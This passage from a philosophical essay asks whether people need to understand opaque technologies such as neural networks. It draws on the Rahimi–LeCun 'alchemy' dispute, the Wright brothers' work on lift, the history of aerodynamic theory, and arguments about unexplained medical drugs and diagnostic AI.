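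Being able to repair a machine is a practical benefit, and it would disappear if machines never broke. Crawford cares more about what sort of person the owner becomes. He admires competence and independence, and thinks that people who have them live better. This resembles Pritchard's claim that achievements have final value, and it has the same limitation, since nobody has time to achieve everything. A person can learn to maintain a motorcycle, and perhaps a car and a boiler, but will still depend on strangers for her telephone and drinking water. Crawford gives people a good reason to understand some of their tools. He also points out something Weber overlooked, that a company can stop users from finding out how a machine works even when its own engineers know.

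### Users who stop asking for reasons

A newer argument ties the understanding of technology to moral character. Khalili (2023), in *Against the opacity, and for a qualitative understanding, of artificially intelligent technologies*, draws on virtue ethics, the tradition that judges actions and ways of life by the character they express and develop. He argues from two premises:

1. Opaque AI technologies suit users who don't care about understanding the decisions, made with those technologies, that affect their lives.
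2. People who don't care about understanding such decisions fail to realise their moral capacity.

He concludes that these technologies are unsuitable for anyone who gives priority to realising that capacity.

Khalili defends the first premise with Hans Radder's idea that every technology requires people to behave in ways that let it work. A system that makes decisions without giving reasons works smoothly only if people don't insist on reasons. If all the applicants for a job refused to proceed until someone explained how the software would rank them, the software would be of little use. Khalili infers that such systems discourage people from asking for reasons, and over time help to produce people who don't want to ask. For the second premise, he relies on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who holds that a virtuous person needs "moral perspective", a reliable tendency to notice and understand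 what matters morally in a situation. Someone who has lost interest in the reasons for decisions will notice less of what matters morally, and so will find it harder to be just or caring.

Khalili's argument does not apply to machines like trams. He says that people do nothing wrong when they drive cars or look at LED screens without understanding them. He thinks AI is different because people hand over decisions to it. His main example is a plan by Iran's science ministry to use AI in recruiting university staff. He also discusses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a dating system assigns each couple an expiry date, and a couple who ask why are told only that everything happens for a reason.

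Even in these cases, Khalili asks only for what he calls qualitative understanding, which doesn't require users to understand the computations. An applicant should know which parts of a CV raise or lower her chances and be able to judge whether the selection is fair. Someone using the dating system should know why it matched them with a particular person. People could have this understanding while the system remained opaque in other respects, as long as the account they received was true.

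The first premise is the weaker one. A system can suit indifferent people without making people indifferent. An applicant who gets no explanation may become angry and join a campaign for one, and many people who care about a decision will conclude, as Hardwig does, that they should leave it to someone better informed. Whether opaque systems dull people's interest in reasons is a question for psychologists, but Khalili supports his answer with philosophical accounts of technology, including Michel Foucault's account of how institutions shape people, rather than with evidence about users.

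His reason is also hard to classify as principled or practical. It doesn't depend on accuracy, because it would still apply if an opaque system and an explained one selected exactly the same candidates. But Khalili values understanding as a means, for its effect on users' characters. He explicitly denies that explanations are valuable in themselves, and criticises another philosopher, Nathan Colaner, for saying that they can be. He argues that an explanation which helps terrorists plan an attack is not good merely because it increases their knowledge.

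This example doesn't refute Colaner, because the terrorists' understanding might have some value that the harm vastly outweighs, or it might, like the enamelled frying pan, have final value only in some uses. So Khalili's virtue argument is a practical one that counts an unusually wide range of things as results. To exclude it from the equal-performance comparison, we would have to stipulate that both systems leave their users equally thoughtful.

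### The illusion of explanatory depth

All these writers assume that the passenger knows he is ignorant, but psychologists have found that people often don't realise how little they understand. Many adults who have learnt to ride a bicycle, for example, will draw one with the chain looped around both wheels, which would make it nearly impossible to steer. Regular cyclists rarely make this mistake.

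Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the effect in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learnt to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these, with each step causing the next. They then tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After trying to explain the items, they rated their understanding lower on the same scale than they had at the start.

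People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence would not explain this pattern. Researchers have since found the illusion in experts and in children. Keil (2003) reports that participants were greatly surprised by their own ignorance. How much their ratings fall depends on the task, though. People who get the bicycle wrong lower their ratings only slightly afterwards, perhaps because nobody has made them explain why their version wouldn't work.

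*Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* also found the fall for political policies, replicating it with a much larger sample than earlier studies. The researchers had expected people who had just discovered the limits of their understanding to be more open to a persuasive argument, but these people were less open to one.

One cause may be that people confuse understanding how to use a device with understanding how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks how it works. They want to know which buttons to press, and an explanation of short-range radio waves wouldn't help. When people who can operate a device are asked whether they know how it works, they may answer the easier question of whether they know how to use it.

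Another cause is closer to Weber's example. In the four experiments of *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, people read about unfamiliar natural phenomena and rated their own understanding higher when they learnt that scientists understood the phenomenon, even though they received no explanation of it. In one experiment the effect disappeared when the scientists were keeping the explanation secret. People seem to treat an explanation they could get as one they already partly have. Weber thought modern people believed they could find out how things work, but these participants felt they already partly knew.

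People can make a similar mistake with tools that nobody understands. Someone who assumes that a chatbot's makers can explain its answers may feel that they understand the chatbot fairly well themselves, when even its makers do not. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as search engines and AI make information easier to find, because people may believe they know whatever they could look up.

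These findings make it harder to use people's contentment as evidence that understanding matters little for its own sake. Hardly anyone misses understanding in daily life, but people who believe they already understand a zip have no reason to miss it. Their surprise when they fail to explain it suggests that they had thought of themselves as people who understood such things. It doesn't show that they were worse off before the experiment, and presumably few of them went on to learn how zips work. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that the illusion may even be useful, because people could pursue explanations forever and a feeling of having understood enough lets them stop.

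### Each user, or only someone

People who can't explain how a zip works still cope, because they know whom to ask. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) reports that adults have a strong sense of who knows what, and use it to find information, defer to the right experts and support their own incomplete understanding.

For nearly all practical purposes, people don't need to understand a machine if they can get help from someone who does. A passenger on a broken-down tram needs a mechanic, and would gain little from knowing a bit about tram repair. The exceptions are when help would come too late, or when the expert has an incentive to mislead the user, as a garage may when it recommends an expensive repair.

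The principled reasons are more divided. If understanding how a tram works has final value, the mechanic gains it and the passenger doesn't, and the same goes for the competence that Crawford admires. These are reasons for each person to understand some things well, but not necessarily the tools they rely on. A passenger who knows nothing about trams but a great deal about bees may have all the understanding that a good life requires. Weber's example supports a requirement on the tool rather than its user, which is that an explanation should exist and be open to anyone who wants it. A society can meet this requirement for thousands of machines, because a few people can meet it on everyone's behalf.

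Those people don't each have to understand a whole machine. One engineer may know the tram's motor, another the signalling and a third the power supply, and perhaps nobody could explain the entire system alone. It is debatable whether the engineers together understand it the way one person understands a can opener. But for any question the passenger is likely to ask, one of them will have an answer, and the others can check how it fits with what they know. The people who build a large neural network similarly divide their work between the chips, the training data and the code, but perhaps none of them can tell a user why the network gave one answer rather than another.

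## The aeroplane and the theory of lift

Nobody can yet explain a large neural network the way engineers can explain a tram, perhaps only because neural networks are young. Researchers who defend AI in this way often cite the aeroplane, which flew before anyone had a satisfactory theory of how wings produce lift. They argue that understanding usually comes after a tool works, and that it isn't odd to rely on the tool in the meantime. The comparison became well known through an argument between two researchers in December 2017.

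### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at a leading machine-learning conference for a paper he had written with Ben Recht ten years earlier. In his speech, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited the alchemists with real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to throw out most of their theories. Rahimi thought machine learning was in a similar state, because its methods worked but researchers often couldn't say why. Those methods were already affecting health care and public debate, and he wanted to live in a society that builds such systems on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

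Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook and had done much of the early work on neural networks, replied the next day. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he calls the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agrees that understanding is good, but he says that inventing new methods is also important and that in the history of technology the invention has almost always come before the theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the aerodynamics of flight. He thinks this happens because theorists prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they matter in practice.

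LeCun also complained that researchers in his own field had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked, because nobody could prove that training would settle on a good solution. They turned to methods that had better proofs but worse results. He compared them to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* defends the searcher, arguing that someone who wants to learn the terrain as well as find the keys may do well to start where the light is good and work outwards.

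In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi is milder than in his speech and accepts that alchemical methods are important and speed up the field. He says the problem is teaching, and that mathematics for its own sake won't help. The best practitioners have developed good intuitions by running many experiments, but newcomers hear only about entire models, not the small parts that make them work. He was asking for simple experiments and theorems that would pass those intuitions on.

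According to a report in *Science* quoted by MindBlog (2018), his proposals included ablation studies, in which researchers delete the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see what each contributes. He also wanted researchers to check whether an improvement in one area had made performance worse in another. Nothing in LeCun's reply conflicts with these modest requests. LeCun agreed about the teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would ever exist. According to Synced, he pointed out that physicists have no exact general solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity, or for the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids such as air.

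### What the Wrights had measured

When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 they had no theory of lift, but they did have a formula for it, and they had worked hard to get its numbers right. NASA sets the formula out on its pages about their aircraft:

L = k × S × V² × C

L is the lift in pounds, S is the area of the wings in square feet, and V is the speed of the air past them in miles per hour. The constant k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. Engineers called it Smeaton's coefficient, after the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton. The lift coefficient, C, is the ratio of the wing's lift to the force on a flat plate of the same area that meets the air head-on at the same speed. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air.

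Measuring k is difficult, and published values ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005. The Wrights began with 0.005. They took their values of C from Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made many successful glides in the 1890s and published tables of his measurements. Using these values, they designed their 1901 glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a wind of 15 miles per hour, but in that wind it could barely lift its own 100 pounds.

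They flew the glider as a kite and measured the rope's pull and angle, from which they could work out the lift and drag by trigonometry. These flights suggested that k was about 0.0033. Centennial of Flight's *The Wright Story* also traces the new value to the 1901 flights, although popular accounts tend to credit it to the wind tunnel. NASA reports that the glider produced only a third of the predicted lift. Changing k from 0.005 to 0.0033 lowers the prediction only to about two thirds of what it was, so something had to be wrong with C as well.

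The brothers built the wind tunnel to find out. It was a wooden box with a fan at one end and a balance inside made of old hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. In *The Story of the Wright Brothers Wind Tunnel*, Engler explains how the balance worked. A small metal wing sat on it above flat strips that faced the wind and had the same total area as the wing. The lift on the wing pulled the balance to one side, and the pressure on the strips pushed it back. Both forces depend in the same way on k, the area and the square of the speed, so these cancel out. After the brothers corrected for the wing's drag, the sine of the balance's resting angle equalled the lift coefficient, C, so they could measure it without relying on anybody's value of k.

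The Wright brothers made between one and two hundred model wings and chose about thirty for careful study, changing only one feature from one model to the next. Rahimi was asking for much the same kind of experiment. The brothers learnt that Lilienthal's figures were correct for his own wings, which had a rather short span and curved outlines, but didn't apply to the long, thin, rectangular wings they preferred. The 1902 glider they designed from their own tables produced the lift they expected.

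The powered Flyer of 1903 shows how much k mattered. The Museum of Flight's *wright 1903 flyer replica* gives it a wing area of 510 square feet and a weight of 750 pounds with the pilot. Orville Wright, in *How We Made The First Flight*, puts its speed through the air at a little over 45 feet per second, which is about 30.7 miles per hour. In steady flight the lift equals the weight, so with k at 0.0033:

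750 = 0.0033 × 510 × 30.7² × C

This makes C about 0.47, though the figure is rough because the first flight was short and bumpy. Someone who used the same C with the accepted k of 0.005 would have predicted a lift of about 1,140 pounds, about 50% more than the true figure. They would also have concluded that 340 square feet of wing could carry 750 pounds. At that speed, wings of that size would have lifted only about 500 pounds, less than the 605 pounds the Flyer weighed without a pilot.

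The brothers came closer to theory when they designed their propellers. They had assumed they could take the theory of ships' propellers from library books and substitute air for water. But the formulas in the books were all empirical, and the brothers had no way to adapt them to air. They had neither the time nor the money for a long series of trials, and Orville recalls that they decided to "rely more on theory" than marine engineers did. They treated a propeller as a wing travelling in a spiral. Working out the consequences took them months, and after some of their arguments each found that he now held the other's original position.

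Ten years later, Orville was amazed that he and Wilbur had dared to try a new machine in a 27-mile-an-hour wind. He attributed their confidence to their practice on gliders and their calculations. LeCun is right that no full theory of flight existed in 1903, but the example doesn't support building things and seeing what happens, because the brothers knew roughly what their machine would lift before they took it outside.

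They also had some of what it takes to understand a wing. They could predict how the lift would change if they altered the curve, the span or the angle, at least within the range they had tested, but they couldn't explain why, and this limited how far they could trust their formula. NASA derives k from modern theory and gets about 0.0033, but this value depends on the density of the air, so k is smaller at high altitude, where the air is thinner. A pilot couldn't have learned this from the brothers' formula, though their own machines never climbed high enough for it to matter.

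### Circulation and its critics

The theory that physicists now use to calculate lift developed on both sides of 1903. Its main formula is short:

lift per unit of span = air density × airspeed × circulation

The flow of air past a wing can be treated as the sum of two simpler flows. One is a uniform stream from front to back, and the other runs round the wing, backwards over the top and forwards underneath. Circulation measures the strength of this second flow. No air actually travels round the wing in a loop, but adding the two flows together gives faster air above the wing and slower air below it. By Bernoulli's theorem, faster air in such a flow has lower pressure, so the air pushes up from below harder than down from above. To calculate the circulation, one multiplies the air's speed along each stretch of a closed path around the wing by the length of that stretch, then adds up the results.

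The Flyer can serve as an example again. It had two wings, one above the other, each about 40 feet long, so every foot of wing had to carry about 9.3 pounds. At 45 feet per second in air of normal density, the formula requires a circulation of about 87 square feet per second. The wings were about 6.3 feet from front to back, which makes the path round one of them about 12.6 feet long. On average, then, the circulation added about 7 feet per second to the speed of the air above the wing and took away 7 feet per second below it. The air passed over the top at roughly 52 feet per second and under the bottom at 38. (This ignores the effect of one wing on the other and the loss of lift at the tips.)

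The German mathematician Wilhelm Kutta and the Russian Nikolai Joukowski worked out the mathematics between 1902 and 1906, and the English engineer Frederick Lanchester reached similar ideas independently. They assumed that air leaves the sharp rear edge of a wing smoothly. Only one amount of circulation makes this happen for a given wing at a given angle and speed, so a mathematician can calculate the wing's lift from its shape without testing it in a wind tunnel.

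Leading British experts rejected the circulation theory for years. The sociologist David Bloor describes the episode in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), a history of the rival theories between 1909 and 1930. The government's advisory committee on aeronautics, whose president was Lord Rayleigh, relied on physicists and mathematicians who had mostly trained at Cambridge. Their serious objection was that the theory explained lift by a circulation that its own assumptions ruled out. It treated air as a perfect fluid, which has no friction, and a wing that starts from rest in a perfect fluid can never acquire any circulation. British researchers worked instead on an idea of Rayleigh's, in which a region of dead air forms behind the wing, but it predicted far too little lift.

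In Göttingen, Ludwig Prandtl and his colleagues belonged to a tradition of engineering mathematics and were happy to use an idealisation that gave the right answers. The British wanted a theory that started from the properties of real air. Bloor attributes the disagreement to these different standards for a good theory, rather than to British foolishness. The British accepted the Göttingen theory in the 1920s, after Hermann Glauert, a Cambridge-trained researcher, studied the work and argued for it in Britain, and British experiments found about as much circulation around a wing as the theory required.

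This history is uncomfortable for anyone who thinks we should insist on understanding. The British had the stricter standard of explanation, and they spent a decade on the less useful theory. LeCun says researchers in his field did something similar when they gave up neural networks for methods with better proofs. Still, the British had found a real gap, and closing it took an idea about friction.

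In 1904 Prandtl proposed that friction matters mainly in a thin layer of air next to the surface, now called the boundary layer, and that outside it air behaves almost like a perfect fluid. When a wing starts to move, friction stops the air from flowing round the sharp rear edge, and a small vortex breaks off and stays behind. This leaves an equal circulation around the wing in the opposite direction. The boundary layer also explains stalling. If the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, the slow air near the surface can't follow the curve, so the flow separates from the wing and much of the lift disappears.

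By the end of the First World War Prandtl had extended the theory to wings with ends. High-pressure air under a real wing escapes round the tips towards the low pressure on top and leaves a trail of vortices, and producing these costs energy. The cost appears as extra drag. For the most efficient distribution of lift along the wing, the coefficient of this drag is:

(lift coefficient)² ÷ (π × aspect ratio)

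The aspect ratio is the square of the span divided by the area, so it is high for long, narrow wings. Doubling it halves this part of the drag. The Wrights had found by measurement that long, narrow wings were better, and Prandtl could explain why and calculate by how much. His theory also let engineers convert measurements from a wing of one aspect ratio into figures for another. With it, the Wrights could have corrected Lilienthal's tables for at least this difference between his wings and theirs.

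The benefits to designers were therefore large and practical. They could compare wings on paper and test only the promising ones in a wind tunnel. Today they use computers to find approximate solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations. Macquarie University's *How do planes stay in the air?* reports that airliners produced 18 pounds of lift for each pound of drag when the Boeing 747 entered service in 1970, and that the recent 787 produces 21. That is about 14 per cent less drag for the same lift.

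Relying on theory could also lead to a bad design. Scientific American's *No One Can Explain Why Planes Stay in the Air* describes how Albert Einstein worked out an explanation of lift in 1916 by treating air as a perfect fluid, and proposed a wing with a hump on top to speed up the air. A Berlin company built an aeroplane with this wing, and the test pilot said it waddled in the air like a pregnant duck. The Wrights had made much better wings with better measurements and less theory.

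### Flying with a false explanation

Many people, including pilots, have learnt a false explanation of lift. According to this explanation, the top of a wing is more curved than the bottom, so air going over the top has further to travel. It must move faster to rejoin the air from underneath at the rear edge, and faster air has lower pressure. The last step is correct, but nothing makes the two streams arrive together, and the upper one reaches the rear edge well before the lower one.

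The popular account's numbers are also wrong. For air to pass above and below the Flyer's wings in equal times at the speeds calculated earlier, the upper surfaces would have had to be about a third longer than the lower ones. But the wings were thin, and the two surfaces were nearly the same length. Explain That Stuff points out that paper aeroplanes fly with flat wings and that stunt planes have wings with the same curve on both sides. It quotes the Cambridge aerodynamicist Holger Babinsky, who says that the popular account "gives the correct answer" by a nonsensical physical argument.

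A pilot who believes this account can fly safely. She needs to know that a slower aeroplane must hold its wings at a steeper angle to stay up, and that beyond a certain angle they will stall. Her instructors teach her this directly, and she practises until it is a habit. She never has to deduce it from an explanation of lift, and she couldn't deduce it from the false one, which doesn't mention angles. She thinks she understands more than she does, as many owners of zips and bicycles do, but the mistake does her no harm.

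Replacing a false explanation of lift with a true one might therefore change nothing that a pilot does. If she would still be better off with the true one, the reason must be principled. Some pilots seem to want the true explanation. Discover describes a physicist, Anderson, who took up flying a Cessna while he was working at Los Alamos in New Mexico. He had never accepted the usual story about lift, and not knowing the right one bothered him most when he started to fly. Years later he telephoned an aeronautics expert, who told him that the wing pushes air down and so the air pushes the wing up. There is no sign that this improved his flying. His curiosity shows that he cared about the answer, although, as Bergström would point out, wanting something for its own sake doesn't make it good in itself.

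People still dispute whether even experts can fully explain lift. In 2020, Scientific American reported little serious disagreement about the mathematical theory but plenty about how to explain lift in ordinary language. Bernoulli's theorem connects speed and pressure but doesn't explain why the air above the wing speeds up. Newton's law of action and reaction explains the upward push as a reaction to the wing pushing air downwards, but doesn't account for the low pressure on top.

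Doug McLean, who spent most of his career as an engineer at Boeing, has tried to combine several effects into one explanation. The air turns downwards, its speed changes, and low pressure forms above the wing and high pressure below it, and each of these helps to sustain the others. He admits that this is circular cause and effect, but denies that the lift comes from nothing, because it all depends on the wing moving through the air. Mark Drela of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology starts with the air above the wing. He argues that if it went straight on instead of following the wing's curve, it would leave a vacuum, which would suck it back down. Babinsky objects that this makes it hard to see why the flow sometimes does break away from the wing. Drela concedes that no explanation will satisfy everyone.

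The article's title overstates the problem. Engineers can predict how changing a wing's span, curve or angle will affect lift, and they can explain why in terms of circulation, boundary layers and vortices, so by any ordinary standard they understand it. They lack a short account in which one thing causes the next, and there may not be one, because pressure and speed affect each other at the same time.

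Scientific American's reason for doubt is that equations alone are not explanations. People who study neural networks could say the same, since they can write down every calculation a network performs. But aerodynamics has a small set of ideas that connect the equations to how an aeroplane behaves. A student can learn what a boundary layer is in an afternoon and use the idea to predict when a wing will stall. Researchers are still looking for ideas that are as useful for understanding large neural networks.

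### Does practice usually come first?

The steam engine fits LeCun's pattern better than the aeroplane does. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century when Sadi Carnot asked, in 1824, how much work a given amount of heat could produce. In modern terms, no engine can turn more than 1 − Tc/Th of its heat into work, where Th and Tc are the temperatures, in kelvin, of its heat source and its cold surroundings. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and surroundings at 20°C (293 kelvin), the limit is about 21 per cent. Better valves or pistons could not beat this limit, but hotter steam would raise it. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* presents the laws of thermodynamics, which apply to everything in nature, as the product of this tinkering. LeCun says that blaming his field for its lack of theory is like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

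Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who works on the ethics of machine learning, thinks the comparison with older technology fails. He told VentureBeat that engineers used to build on natural science, so they understood the underlying mechanisms. Engineers know how to dam a stream or a river, for example, because theory covers the basic dynamics at any size. In his view, large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have grown bigger than anyone knows how to investigate.

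This is a fair description of dams but not of steam engines, which came before the science that explains their efficiency. The aeroplane is in between. The Wrights knew Newton's laws, and mathematicians had written the Navier-Stokes equations in the nineteenth century, so in one sense the basic science of flight was complete before anyone flew. But nobody could solve those equations for a wing, and the brothers did not use them.

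Neural networks may be in a similar position. Researchers write the rules of training themselves, so in this respect they already have the equivalent of the Navier-Stokes equations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of understanding networks to the complicated ways their parts interact. Prandtl's example also weakens LeCun's doubt about simple theorems, because Prandtl found approximations that were simple enough to teach and accurate enough to use in building aeroplanes, without ever solving the equations of fluid flow in general.

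However, one difference between wings and networks supports Gilbert. Air is much the same over every wing, so a theory tested on one wing carries over to others. But what a network learns depends on its data, which might be all the text on the internet, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a simple description of such data.

Another weakness of LeCun's list of inventions is that it includes only technologies that people eventually explained. Such a list is evidence that understanding sometimes comes late, but not that it always comes. It also leaves out practices that went nowhere, such as trying to make gold, which was the other half of Rahimi's comparison. Doctors have used some drugs for decades before anyone knew how they worked, and in such cases the only way to learn whether people will find an explanation is to look for one.

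### How far a theory of deep learning has come

Nearly nine years after the dispute, researchers still train neural networks largely by methods they found through trial and error. Even Simon and colleagues, who are optimists, call the present understanding primitive and say that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They argue that the beginnings of a theory are now visible. They call this theory "learning mechanics" and want it to describe how a network changes during training, as mechanics describes how objects move.

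They collect several kinds of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly, including networks without the non-linear steps that give ordinary ones their power. They can make other calculations manageable by assuming that the layers are infinitely wide, as physicists simplify a gas by assuming it has infinitely many molecules. The evidence also includes empirical laws, of which the best known are scaling laws. These relate a model's error to its size and the amount of data and computing used to train it. Developers use them to decide how to use their computing budget before committing to a large model.

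Some results already save work. How well training goes depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step. In 2018 the Google researcher François Chollet complained, in the report that MindBlog quotes, that people chose learning rates by folklore. Researchers have since worked out how such settings should change as a network gets wider, so they can tune a small model and apply the result to a large one, much as the Wrights did with their wind tunnel.

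*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of the field, is more reserved. It notes that the standard measures of a model's capacity do not fully explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly can still do well on new data. Theories that treat a network's features as fixed can't by themselves explain how it learns them, and a scaling law does not replace an understanding of the mechanism. A sudden new ability in a larger model may also be an effect of how researchers measured it.

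In aeronautical terms, I would put the field somewhere between the Wrights' wind tunnel and Prandtl's wing theory. Scaling laws resemble the formula with k in that they are useful and well tested, but nobody can be sure where they will stop holding. The exactly solvable cases are more like the early work on perfect fluids, which was good mathematics but described a fluid simpler than air.

A finished theory of this kind could explain how a diagnostic network learns and how accurate it will become, but not necessarily why it flagged a particular mole. Simon and colleagues want to predict broad quantities such as a network's overall performance, and they say their theory should not try to describe everything. They leave the inner workings of trained models mainly to mechanistic interpretability, which they hope will become the biology of deep learning while their own theory becomes its physics.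 The comparison with flight hides this division, because someone who understands lift and knows the shape and speed of a particular wing understands most of what matters about why that wing stays up.

### What is left for the principled case

Nearly all the reasons people give for saying that flight needed a theory are practical. The theory saved tests, reduced drag, explained stalls and showed where the old formulas would fail. Rahimi's speech had a hint of something more, since he described the kind of society he wanted to live in. But he was talking about health care and elections, where poorly understood systems can do damage. In his answer to LeCun, he said he wanted better teaching so that other researchers could become as productive as the best ones. Surprisingly, LeCun came closer to the view that understanding is valuable in itself. He described it as the purpose of many people in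 the field and listed invention as another goal.

Aerodynamics itself may soon provide a test of that view. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss networks that predict quantities such as lift and drag much faster than a full calculation, without necessarily explaining anything. If such a network became as reliable as the best theory for every wing anyone will ever want to build, designers could stop learning about circulation and vortices without making their aeroplanes any less safe or efficient.

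They would no longer see, though, that a soaring albatross, the Wrights' 1902 glider and a modern airliner all benefit from long wings for the same reason. I think that would be a real loss, of the kind Grimm has in mind when he says understanding mirrors the structure of the world. But it would be much smaller than any loss of safety, and nobody thinks the Wrights should have waited for Prandtl's theory before flying.

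We would also lose more understanding of air than of aeroplanes. Simon and colleagues observe that the theory which grew out of early aircraft helped people understand how birds fly, and that thermodynamics explained far more than engines. The machines led people to study something in nature that was worth understanding anyway. Simon and colleagues hope that the principles of learning in artificial networks will help explain biological intelligence. If such principles exist, understanding neural networks could be valuable in the same way as understanding lift. But a complete account of one trained network might still be mostly a record of what happened to be in its training data, and it is harder to say why anyone should want that for its own sake.

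## Medical treatments and diagnostic systems that work without an explanation

Unlike the inventions on LeCun's list, some treatments that doctors rely on still have no full explanation. Others went without one for decades. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but doctors couldn't say how it relieved pain until 1971, when the British pharmacologist John Vane showed that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and swelling. Lithium has gone unexplained for even longer. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed patients with mania, and researchers are still unsure why.

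In Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, says doctors routinely prescribe 4,900 drugs without fully knowing how most of them work. They do so because trials have convinced them that patients benefit. Shah thinks careful testing should be enough for a diagnostic system too. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs a correct forecast but doesn't need to know how it was made.

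### London's case for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London based an argument on this comparison in 2019. Critics of opaque diagnostic systems expect an expert to justify a recommendation with a theory of how things work, as a structural engineer can justify the design of a bridge. London thinks we can reasonably expect this of engineers, because they know nearly all the causes that affect whether a bridge stands up. Medical knowledge is far less complete. About nine in ten drugs that companies begin to develop never win approval, although researchers usually had a theory of why each should work.

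Trusting such theories too much has hurt patients. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than those who took a placebo.

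London adds that doctors' judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with two other illnesses is usually going beyond what any trial has tested. She may not know exactly which features of the case influenced her, and an equally good colleague might decide differently. So a hospital that rejects an opaque program in favour of a doctor's judgement may only be replacing one opaque process with another, and the program's accuracy is easier to measure.

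London concludes that when people know little about the underlying causes, they should choose the system that performs best in tests. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people who visit a clinic with suspicious moles have melanoma. An opaque system that catches 95% of melanomas will miss ten, while an explainable system that catches 90% will miss twenty. If both systems raise the same number of false alarms, a clinic that chooses the explainable one leaves ten more people with an undetected cancer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that some other benefit to patients makes up for such losses.

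He wants regulators to approve a diagnostic system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Before doctors use the system, researchers should compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

*Black-box assisted medical decisions* advises physicians to avoid straightforward uses of opaque systems, but it calls London's point about aspirin and lithium the best objection to that advice.

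The history of aspirin supports London only up to a point. Vane's discovery helped drug companies design new painkillers, although only trials could show whether they were safe. Prostaglandins also protect the lining of the stomach, so the discovery explained why aspirin irritates it. Companies then developed drugs, such as Vioxx, that were meant to relieve pain without irritating the stomach. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

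This history also shows that people can be right to use something unexplained and still have good reason to want the explanation. London argues only that patients shouldn't have to accept worse health outcomes for the sake of explanations. If the two mole systems missed the same number of melanomas, his argument would give the clinic no reason to choose one over the other.

### Reliability in place of reasons

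London says what hospitals should do. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor is entitled to believe a result that nobody can explain. They defend computational reliabilism, which applies reliabilism to the results of computer programs. In their example, if a program that calculates chemotherapy doses is reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, even if they can't follow the calculation.

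Relying on a diagnostic program without an explanation of its results requires evidence that the program is reliable. Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds, all of which come from outside the calculation itself. Developers can compare the program's results with known solutions and experimental data. They can check whether a result depends on an arbitrary simplification in the model. They can also look at how well similar programs have worked, and ask medical experts to judge the program.

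Durán and Jongsma are sceptical of attempts to make an opaque program transparent. Typically a second program produces an explanation of the first, such as a saliency map. But the doctor then needs a reason to think the map is accurate, and if the second program is opaque too, she has the same problem with it as with the first. This is a good objection to explanations added afterwards, but it is less effective against a model simple enough for people to read directly, which needs no second program to explain it. Rudin argues that readable models can often match the accuracy of opaque ones, especially on data such as age, blood pressure and test results. If she is right, doctors will face London's choice between accuracy and explanation less often than he assumes.

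Reliability also depends on where people use a program. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. Even when doctors are justified in believing a program's prediction, they still have to weigh the risks and decide what to do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, so an explanation of the program wouldn't necessarily settle their disagreement.

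Maya Krishnan thinks researchers should directly pursue the goals behind interpretability, and she considers three problems that explanations are supposed to solve. The first is how to justify believing a result, and her answer is again reliability. The second is discrimination, which people can detect by comparing a system's results for different groups. The third is what a doctor should do when she and the system disagree. Krishnan thinks it may be enough to know which features the system considered, since the doctor can then see whether it had the information that worries her. She also complains that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, which makes it a poor target for research.

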